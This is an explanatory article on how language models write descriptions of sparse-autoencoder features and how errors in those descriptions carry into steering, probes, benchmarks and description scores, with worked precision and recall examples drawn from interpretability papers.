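# Errors in automated feature descriptions and their effect on steering datasets, probes and benchmarks

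## How features get descriptions and how the descriptions are reused

Automated feature description is a technique from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks. Researchers split a language model's internal state into many small components called features, collect passages of text on which one feature is active, and have a second language model write a phrase for what the passages share, such as "Eiffel Tower" or "legal terms and court case references". The phrases were first used to help people browse a model's internals. Researchers now also build benchmarks from them and train other models to reproduce them, often without checking whether the phrases fit the features.

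### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model often used in this research, the list has 4,096 entries. Each entry is, loosely, a neuron. Researchers first tried to interpret individual neurons, but most responded to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space of activations.

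A feature is such a direction. It takes a number on every token, and it "fires" when that number is above zero or above a threshold that the researcher has set. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give it in its simplest form:

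$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $x$ holds the activations for one token. The encoder (first line) multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant, and applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Its output $f$ has one entry per feature, and typically fewer than 1% of the entries are above zero on any input. The decoder (second line) adds up the features' directions, each weighted by that feature's entry in $f$, to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$.

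Each feature has two halves. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when feature $i$ fires, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is what the feature adds to the activations when it does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as this pair, because either half can be interpretable without the other.

Training pushes the SAE to reconstruct $x$ accurately with few active features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this by minimising

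$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f \rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the second term and simply kept the $k$ largest entries of $f$, which let them train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.

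Neither version of the objective includes anything about meaning. Training produces a numbered list of directions, and no answer key gives their correct names. Someone has to look at the text on which each direction fires and guess what to call it.

### From neurons to millions of features

OpenAI automated the guessing before SAEs came into wide use. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. GPT-4 was given text excerpts with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on given excerpts. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

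OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons and reported that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000, about a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI also listed two limits that affect later reuse. The method describes a neuron in terms of the input text and leaves out its effects on the rest of the model. The explanations also record only correlations, so even one with a high score may do badly on text unlike the text it came from.

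Cunningham and colleagues applied the procedure to SAE features in September 2023. On average, their features scored higher than neurons or the directions that older decomposition methods find, and this was a large part of the case for SAEs. Individual descriptions varied in quality. Among GPT-4's descriptions of the first five features in one layer, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, and the description of a feature for the number 5 scored highest, at 0.57.

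SAEs now routinely yield between 100,000 and 10 million features per model, according to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026). That is far more than people can inspect by hand, so language models write the descriptions. The cost has also fallen. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

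### The pipeline, step by step

The first step is to run the model on a large body of text and record which features fire where. The open-source pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used 10 million tokens of web text in stretches of 256 tokens. The choice of text matters because a feature that never fires on it gets no description, and one that fires only a few times is described from those few examples. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer on Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired on the web text and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

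Next the researcher picks examples to show. According to Liu and Deng, researchers most often use the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. Paulo and colleagues compared this with other choices. Descriptions based on the top examples were concise and fitted those examples well, but they often missed the weaker activations, which make up most of a feature's activity. Random sampling produced descriptions that covered more of the activations but sometimes fitted the top examples less well. Samples spread evenly over all levels of activation could lead to descriptions too broad to mean much. Some recent work combines top examples with evenly spread ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range.

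The examples go to the explainer, the language model that writes the description. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They gave it 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed after each passage. For passages such as "will return to about its" and "were forced to retreat", the description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". At this setting, a million features cost $200 to describe. Because the passages were so short, the researchers did not expect the explainer to capture features that depend on longer stretches of text.

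The feature fires on all 40 passages, so the explainer gets no examples of similar passages that leave the feature at zero. Its examples show that "stop" comes after "don't", but they give no evidence that the "don't" is necessary for the feature to fire.

A judge, also a language model, then tests the description. In the most common test, the judge is given the description and a mix of passages and picks out the ones on which it thinks the feature fires, which yields a detection score. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, each write one-sentence descriptions and judge the other's, using up to 50 passages where the feature fires and 50 random ones where it does not. This keeps each model from judging its own descriptions, but it still doesn't involve a human. Kim and colleagues describe the arrangement as a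 self-referential loop because language models both write the descriptions and decide whether they are good.

The last step is publication, mostly on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features, example texts and automated descriptions for many models. Feature 21,576 at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B Instruct has the description "Eiffel Tower" there, written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A feature at layer 25 of the base version of the same model has the description "references to famous landmarks, particularly in Paris", written by GPT-4o mini in a run that Neuronpedia lists as triggered by a bot. The two descriptions come from different explainers and different prompts. This matters because, as Kim and colleagues note, different explainers often give contradictory descriptions of the same feature.

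Descriptions also change after publication. In June 2025 Neuronpedia introduced a new method, *np_max-act-logits*, to fix problems with its existing one. The new method shows the explainer 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update*, from November 2025, reports that the site had rewritten many descriptions for Gemma Scope, a widely used set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Anyone can export the descriptions in bulk, so a dataset built from an older export still contains the older wording.

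### Precision and recall

A description can cover too much, which lowers its precision, or too little, which lowers its recall. Precision is the share of texts matching the description that activate the feature. Recall is the share of texts activating the feature that match the description.

The standard example of an overly broad description comes from the 2023 OpenAI project. A neuron responded at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" still got a high score. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with finding this neuron and with first noticing that explanations were too broad. In EleutherAI's variant, a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

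In a hypothetical corpus, 1,000 passages contain the word "stop", and a feature fires on exactly the 40 where the word follows "don't" or "won't". If an explainer describes the feature as "the word stop", the description matches all 40, so its recall is 100%. But it also matches the other 960 passages, so its precision is 4%. If another explainer sees only examples with "don't" and writes "stop after don't", the description matches 25 of the 40, for a recall of 62.5%. The feature fires on every passage that matches this description, so its precision is 100%.

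Now suppose someone reads the description and uses the feature to detect what it describes. The question has turned around. Before, the feature's activity was the truth and the description was the guess; now the description sets the task and the feature does the guessing. With $F$ for the passages on which the feature fires and $D$ for the passages that match the description,

$$\text{precision of the description} = \frac{|F \cap D|}{|D|} = \text{recall of the feature as a detector},$$

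$$\text{recall of the description} = \frac{|F \cap D|}{|F|} = \text{precision of the feature as a detector}.$$

| | "the word stop" | "stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that match the description | 1,000 | 25 |
| Passages on which the feature fires | 40 | 40 |
| Passages in both groups | 40 | 25 |
| Precision of the description | 4% | 100% |
| Recall of the description | 100% | 62.5% |
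| Described cases that the feature misses | 96% | 0% |
| Firings that are false alarms | 0% | 37.5% |

If a feature's description has 4% precision, a detector that uses the feature to find what the description names will miss 96% of cases. The description doesn't change how the feature itself works. Papers on descriptions and papers on detectors both report "precision" and "recall", but the description's precision is the detector's recall, and vice versa. A reader who carries a figure from one kind of paper to the other without swapping the terms will expect the wrong kind of error.

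Real features behave much like the invented one. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires almost only on apostrophes, but not on all of them; other features fire on the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". The natural description, "apostrophes", is therefore too broad. Bricken and colleagues traced how such narrow features appear as dictionaries grow. In an SAE with 512 features, a single feature fired on all text in base64, a scheme for encoding data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features there were three: one mainly for the letters, one mainly for the digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The last took some investigation to identify, and an explainer looking at its top examples could easily describe it as just "base64 strings". In one of their larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features responded primarily to the word "the", each in different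 contexts. Gao and colleagues expected overly broad descriptions to become a more serious problem with scale because larger SAEs have sparser and more specific features.

Both numbers also depend on the corpus. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the corpus, the description "Tom" gets a perfect score, and the missing condition can be detected only on other text.

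### How researchers reuse descriptions

One use of descriptions is finding a feature to steer with. Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change what it writes; with an SAE, this is usually done by adding a multiple of the feature's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Neuronpedia lets users search some 50 million features and other vectors by typing in a concept, and ranks the results by how similar their descriptions are in meaning to the query. Errors in descriptions affect which feature the user chooses, because the ranking only compares text. A wrong description can put the wrong feature at the top, and when many features share a description, the user cannot tell them apart from the text.

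Even correct descriptions can be unsuitable for steering, because most are input-side, meaning they state what makes a feature fire. Steering requires an output-side description, which states what the model writes more of when the feature is amplified. When Cunningham and colleagues removed the apostrophe feature, the main effect was to make the model less likely to write "s" next, so amplifying it should produce more of the letter "s" and not more apostrophes. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs, so a search for "reputation" could well miss it.

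Descriptions are also used to build probes and benchmarks. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a concept, and it needs labelled examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took its list of concepts from feature descriptions and used a language model to write the texts. Here the error enters when the texts are labelled. Given "the word stop", the writing model will produce sentences about bus stops and full stops and label them as positive, but the "don't stop" feature will stay at zero on nearly all of them. A probe trained on the same sentences avoids this problem because the sentences define its task. If a benchmark then ranks the probe above the feature, part of the difference may come from the description, but the ranking alone doesn't show how much.

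Other researchers train models on the descriptions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to describe a feature directly from its vector, using Neuronpedia's descriptions as "ground-truth explanations". Any errors in those descriptions therefore become part of the training targets. They can also distort the evaluation, because one of the two measures has a judge compare the model's answer with the Neuronpedia description, so a model scores points for repeating a mistake and loses them for correcting it. The other measure avoids this problem by comparing predicted activations with real ones.

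*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a trained explainer and a judge that first checks each reference description against passages on which the feature fires. This check should remove descriptions that are plainly wrong or too narrow. It would probably keep "the word stop" as a description of the "don't stop" feature, because the description fits every passage on which that feature fires.

Finally, some tools show descriptions to their users. An interactive article by Google PAIR, a research group at Google, lays out 16,384 Gemma Scope features on a map. Readers can hover over a point to see its description or search for a feature by name. A language model also wrote the names of the clusters on the map. In such a tool, the error arises when a person reads the description, and its direction follows from the table above. If a feature described as "the word stop" does not fire on a passage, the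 user may conclude that the word is absent, but the feature does not fire on 96% of the passages that contain it either. If the description is "stop after don't", the user may make the opposite error and take a firing caused by "won't stop" as evidence of "don't stop".

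## What a high description score does and does not show

A published description often comes with a score, which may be the only evidence of quality available to someone who wants to reuse the description. A high score means that a judge given the description did well on one test. How much that shows depends on the texts in the test, and the usual tests contain very few on which an overly broad description would fail.

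### How the scoring methods work

The oldest method is simulation, OpenAI's 2023 test, which scores a description by the correlation between predicted and real activations on every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that simulation for 100,000 features, with 100 passages each, would cost $3,600 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, or $18,700 if the provider hid token probabilities and the judge had to predict one token at a time. They also argued that predicting exact activations is unnecessary. An SAE feature is at zero on almost every token, so a description that correctly predicts whether the feature fires already accounts for most of the variation in its activity. They therefore designed cheaper tests that treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier.

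Detection costs $588 for the same number of features, and the judge decides only whether the feature fires somewhere in a passage. Fuzzing costs $676. Some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the right ones. If the description is about the tight end position in American football, a passage with "tight end" marked is correct, and a passage about line coaches with the word "about" marked is incorrect.

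A description can score well on one of these tests and badly on another. One feature description in Gemma 2 9B, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. In fuzzing, "is" was already marked in the passage, and the judge could see that it fitted the description. In detection, the judge had to guess which sentences activate the feature without any marks, and nearly every English sentence contains a verb of this kind. Another description, of web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because in simulation the judge must also work out which part of the address activates the feature. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation between detection and simulation was only 0.44.

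Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with ratings from people, who judged on a four-point scale how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 passages. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The top rating meant that the description accounted for the tokens on which the feature fired. If a feature fires only on "don't stop", the description "the word stop" would earn the top rating on every passage where the feature fires, so the human ratings are probably no more useful than the scores for identifying descriptions that are too broad.

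Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test input-side descriptions. Intervention scoring tests output-side ones. The model writes one text with the feature amplified and one without, and a judge model $M$ estimates how probable the description is after reading each:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_M(z \mid t_{\text{amplified}}) - \log p_M(z \mid t_{\text{plain}})\right]$$

Here $z$ is the description, and the average runs over many prompts. The score is high if the amplified text makes the description much more probable. A strong enough intervention makes a model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe, so the researchers compare only interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities.

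In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores and fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation. Some features with poor input-side descriptions had effects that were easy to describe. For example, the feature that promotes words about reputation had a detection score of only 0.6. But the intervention and fuzzing scores were for different descriptions, because the researchers wrote new descriptions for the intervention test based on the features' effects. A high intervention score is therefore not evidence that an input-side description of the same feature is accurate.

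### A 95% score on a rare feature

To compare description methods, Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 passages where it fires and 100 where it does not. In ordinary text, most features fire far less often, in less than 0.1% of the data.

Suppose a feature fires on 1 text in 1,000. A judge using its description accepts 95% of the texts on which the feature fires and 5% of the others. The judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on the two groups, is 95%. On a million natural texts, the judge would accept 950 of the 1,000 on which the feature fires and 49,950 of the others.

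| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Texts the judge accepts | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |

If $\pi$ is the share of texts on which the feature fires, $s$ the share of those that the judge accepts, and $q$ the share of the other texts that it accepts, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)\,q} = \frac{950}{50{,}900} \approx 1.9\%.$$

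In a test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts, $\pi$ is 0.5 and the same judge has a precision of 95%. Balanced accuracy does not depend on $\pi$, so it stays the same however rare the feature is. The same is true of AUROC, another common score, which is the chance that the judge ranks a random firing text above a random non-firing one.

Most descriptions also fall short of 95% balanced accuracy. In the researchers' main set-up, the median detection accuracy was 74%. At that accuracy, if the error rate were the same in both groups, precision at the same base rate would be about 0.3%.

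The 5% of wrongly accepted texts can have two causes, and the score is the same for both. The judge may accept texts that do not match the description, a problem that a better judge would solve. Or the texts may match the description but leave the feature at zero, in which case the description is too broad.

A test of this size is also too small to measure how often the judge wrongly accepts a text. The judge can accept at most about 1 in 1,000 of the texts on which the feature does not fire if at least half of the texts it accepts are to be correct. A judge that makes no mistakes on 100 random texts could still plausibly have a true error rate of 3%, which would make its precision about 3% as well.

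Even with a perfect judge, an overly broad description can score 100%. Suppose the 1,000 passages that contain "stop" belong to a corpus of a million, and the "don't stop" feature fires on 40 of those 1,000. About 1 in 1,000 of the passages where the feature does not fire contains "stop", so a random sample of 100 of them has about a 91% chance of containing no "stop". In that case, the description "the word stop" scores 100%, although its precision is 4%.

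Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages cannot show whether a feature fires on a token in general or only in a specific context, because the token is unlikely to appear in them. They suggest finding counterexamples through features with similar directions. This would be one way to get hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the described concept but do not activate the feature.

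### One description for many features

Random negatives also leave open whether a description picks out one feature or fits dozens. Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, calls the latter "descriptive collision". In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, from May 2026, the collision cluster of a feature $f$ is the set of all features with the same description:

$$C_E(f) = \{\,g \in \mathcal{F} : E(g) = E(f)\,\},$$

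where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of features and $E(f)$ is the description of $f$. Collision differs from the problem of a feature with several meanings. Every description in a cluster can be true of its feature, and a reader still cannot tell from the text which feature it belongs to.

McCann counted how many features shared a description among 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, a small research model. (McCann also reports 470 Gemma and 277 Pythia features with one duplicate, which would make 746, and does not explain the difference.) People had written the descriptions by hand for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a project on how features work together to produce a model's behaviour. The 722 features had only 235 different descriptions, and 82.1% of the features shared a description with at least one other. The most common description, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features. More than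 half of the descriptions occurred only once, and the ten most common covered 38.9% of the features.

McCann also expressed the loss in bits. Identifying one feature out of $N = 722$ takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits. If $n_a$ features share the description $a$, a description supplies on average

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a = 6.65 \text{ bits}.$$

The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. Some of the information that would distinguish them is in the annotators' notes, which are a separate field, so anyone who exports only the descriptions loses it. For example, the annotators noted that one "plural nouns" feature fired in algebra, another in scientific contexts and another in several languages.

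McCann then proves that detection scores cannot reveal collisions between features that have the same description and fire on exactly the same test texts. Any score that depends only on the description and on where the feature fires will be the same for both. This follows immediately, but the premise is very strong, because two such features are one feature as far as the test goes. If their firing patterns differ, their scores can differ too. For example, a random passage of English will often contain a plural noun, so a detection test should mark down the description "plural nouns" for a feature that fires only on plural nouns in algebra.

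The practical worry is better founded than the proposition. Suppose one feature fires on "stop" after "don't" and another on "stop" after "can't", and both have the description "the word stop". They never fire on the same occurrence of the word, so the proposition does not cover them. Both descriptions still score close to 100%, because random negatives rarely contain "stop". Scoring with random negatives therefore fails to distinguish features that share a description when what it describes is rare in ordinary text.

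McCann's remedy is a discrimination score. For each feature $f$, the researcher finds the $k$ features whose firing patterns overlap most with it, a set $\mathcal{D}(f)$. For each neighbour $g$, the judge sees a text $t^+$ on which only $f$ fires and a text $t^-$ on which only $g$ fires. Using the description of $f$, it estimates how likely $f$ is to fire on each:

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{D}(f)} \Pr\left[J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\right].$$

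A description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the procedure takes roughly 32 times as much compute as one detection score. McCann gives the algorithm but did not run it, so there are no results for real descriptions. The score is also undefined for two features that fire on exactly the same texts, because no text separates them. This is the only case the proposition covers.

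A proposal that would take less work is to divide the detection score by the size of the cluster, which would cut the score for "plural nouns" by a factor of 101. But this would penalise accurate descriptions of features that recur from layer to layer, and slightly rewording a description would avoid the penalty.

The figure of 82.1% probably does not carry over to automated descriptions, although McCann expects those to collide at least as often because the human annotators had more time and fuller data. The features do not appear to be a random sample of a dictionary. The paper does not report how the circuit researchers chose them, but the fifteen most common descriptions all concern grammatical number or gender, such as "promotes singular verbs", "plural subjects" and "she". McCann attributes the higher collision rate in Gemma largely to how many of its features come from the same conceptual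 region. A broader sample of the same size would probably collide less.

Collisions also depend on the length of the descriptions. The human descriptions average three words, but explainers often write whole phrases or sentences, which seldom match letter for letter even when they mean the same thing. But a full dictionary has 100,000 features or more, so it has far more pairs that could collide than a sample of 722. McCann did not count collisions among automated descriptions.

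For someone using a single SAE, only collisions inside that SAE matter. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread across 18 places in the two models, an average of five to six per place. All ten features described as "she" are in the same place, so a user who searched that SAE for "she" would have ten identical results to choose from.

### Scores for models that have learned nothing

Researchers also use average scores as evidence that SAEs find concepts a model has learned. If that is right, the average should fall when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. (A transformer is the type of network that these and most other language models use.) They trained SAEs on each model in several versions:

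- the normal trained model;
- the model before any training;
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, matched to the originals in mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output, left in place;
- a control in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

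Llama 3.1 70B described 100 sampled features from each SAE and judged the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUROC curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap was wider in smaller models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

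One possible explanation is that an SAE can learn features for single words even from a random network, and such features are easy to describe and judge. The same token always enters the network as the same vector, so it leaves a recognisable trace in later layers, which the SAE can turn into a feature. In one of the randomised models, the top examples of one feature all contained the word "small". In the untrained model, another feature's top examples all contained "papers".

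Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation, in its top examples, that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires on only one word has an entropy of zero. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests more abstract features. In the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Features that fired on many different words and still had high scores appeared only in the trained model.

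The experiment does not show that the descriptions are wrong, since "the word small" may accurately describe a feature in a random network. But such features alone can produce a high average score, so a high score is not evidence that the model has learned the concepts or uses them. The researchers do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. They recommend treating the usual measures as "useful but insufficient proxies" and routinely running a randomised baseline.

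Scores fall sharply when the SAE itself has random weights. Paulo and colleagues tested such an SAE on a trained language model and found a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE and 0.51 for descriptions assigned to features at random. A good score therefore requires the SAE to have found some regularity in the text, but that regularity can be as simple as one recurring word.

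### Scoring the same features again

An individual feature's score may be unstable even when the average is stable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of this. It scored features of Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, a Swiss multilingual model, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. It used four corpora, five random draws of ten examples from a feature's top 100, two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini), and three rewordings of each description, with Gemini Flash always as the judge. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, it measured purity, which is high when the texts that activate a feature most strongly also match its description.

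To measure stability they used the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. If every feature keeps its score when the pipeline changes, the ICC is 1. They regard values below 0.5 as poor. The table gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

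| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Drawing new examples from the same corpus changed the scores almost completely. One Pythia feature got nearly the same description in all five draws, with the wording "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" in three of them, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the description barely changed, the difference must have come mainly from the test passages. Comparing the wording of descriptions from different runs therefore cannot replace repeating the test.

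This affects anyone who builds a dataset from the best-scoring features. In Apertus, the top ten features by detection score in one draw and the top ten in another shared, on average, fewer than one feature, about what random selection would give. When only the wording changed, the two top-ten lists shared about nine features.

The effect of changing the corpus is harder to interpret, because a feature for legal language may really behave differently on computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, two corpora of general text.

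They also compared three SAE designs. For detection on Pythia, the choice of corpus accounted for 60% of the variance they attributed to the pipeline and the design, while the design accounted for 1%. The design's share was largest for detection on Apertus, at 11% in the paper's text and 15% in its detailed results. Even if the higher figure is correct, a difference in average score between two papers may reflect their pipelines more than their SAEs.

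Some of the instability probably comes from using small tests. Detection used ten positive and ten negative passages, so one changed answer moved a score by 0.05. In the experiment with different draws, the standard deviation between features was also about 0.05. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, close to chance and far below the 0.76 that Paulo and colleagues reported for other models with much larger tests. When nearly all scores are close to chance, a second run has few real differences between features to reproduce.

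Average simulation scores for the five draws ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 in Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 in Apertus. The draws ranked in the same order in both models, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone. Part of the variation may come from something the runs had in common, such as which ranks among the top 100 examples each draw picked. The results are therefore strong evidence against trusting a single score from a small test, but weaker evidence that a test with hundreds of passages would be equally unstable.

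### What a score is still good for

Scores are most reliable for comparing two descriptions of the same feature on the same passages. In the table above, rewording a description hardly changed its simulation or detection score when the passages were fixed, so a large difference between two descriptions' scores should reflect their content.

Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written from a random sample of a feature's examples with descriptions written from its top examples. For a feature that fires on text about food and leftovers, the explainer that saw the random sample wrote a vague sentence about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection. The explainer that saw the top examples described the food and scored 0.89. For a feature that fires on the word "buffer" and related words, the random sample produced the better description, scoring 0.93 against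 0.74. Without scores, a researcher would have to read examples for every feature to find out which method worked better.

Low scores are also informative. If a judge cannot use a description to tell passages where the feature fires from random ones, the description does little to explain what makes the feature fire. Random negatives make this an easy test, so failing it is more informative than passing it. A pipeline can use the score to discard such descriptions, although some of the features, like the one for reputation, may still have a clear output-side description.

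Average scores over many features can help researchers choose a prompt or an explainer, as long as the features and passages stay the same. Van der Ben and colleagues still regard automated scoring as the most scalable way to interpret individual features and do not want researchers to abandon it. They propose that papers repeat the scoring on several random draws, report how well the results agree, and state the corpus, sampling method and explainer. Repetition would expose unstable scores, but not a flawed description like "the word stop", which scores high on almost every random draw of negatives.

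## Precision and recall measured on text

Tests with random negatives rarely expose an overly broad description. Since 2023 several groups have measured precision and recall directly, first for neurons and then for SAE features, and their figures differ widely. Much of the difference comes from how they chose the texts.

### The best-scoring neuron descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked the highest-scoring descriptions from OpenAI's 2023 project. By their count, about 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, and they drew 300 of these neurons at random.

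The researchers treated a description as a set of strings. For example, the set for "years between 2000 and 2003" includes "2000", "2001" and "the year before 2002". A description is correct if the neuron fires on every string in the set and on nothing else. To find strings that should make the neuron fire but don't, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each one in a sentence. To find strings that make the neuron fire but don't fit the description, they searched a large corpus for strings on which it fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fitted. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid and dropped the rest.

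Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. Neurons did not fire on about a third of the strings that fitted their descriptions, and half of the firings in the test were on strings that did not fit. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday". The descriptions were still informative, with an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.56, compared with 0.00 for descriptions paired with random neurons.

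Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score. All of them scored between 0.8 and 1 on OpenAI's measure, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. Still, choosing a description with a score of 0.95 over one with 0.85 would not have improved accuracy.

The denominator for recall is every test string on which the neuron fires, and the researchers decided how many strings of each kind to include. A different mix would have given a different recall, so 0.50 is not an estimate of how much of a neuron's activity in ordinary text the description covers. Vague wording affects both precision and recall. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain "related to", and "mentions of pizza and related food items" could mean pizza toppings or all of Italian cooking, so the measured precision depends on which reading GPT-3.5 adopts.

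Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons in the way the descriptions suggest. Suppose the model reads "The year after 2023 is", but the researchers replace a neuron's activation with the value it takes on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now write 2001. In symbols, a swap succeeds when

$$\tau\left(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\right) = \tau\left(M(s)\right),$$

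where $b$ is the prompt the model reads, $s$ is the other prompt, $z$ is the value of neuron $a$ on $s$, and $\tau$ extracts the answer from the model's state.

The researchers ran such swaps for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which account for about 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each concept, they swapped groups of neurons chosen at random, by how highly a matching description scored, or by how closely the neuron's activity followed the relevant words. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones. They did better than random on numbers, but still far worse than the neurons chosen by activity. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity followed the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. The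 model therefore had neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them. The test is also hard for any account of single neurons, because the researchers found no task in which swapping just one neuron changed the answer.

### Phrases and patterns

In 2024 Gao and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's score depends disproportionately on recall, so a description with good recall can score well despite poor precision. They did not measure the precision of English descriptions, because having GPT-4 predict activations over enough text was too expensive. Instead they used a cheaper kind of description, a set of word patterns with gaps, which a program can match against any amount of text.

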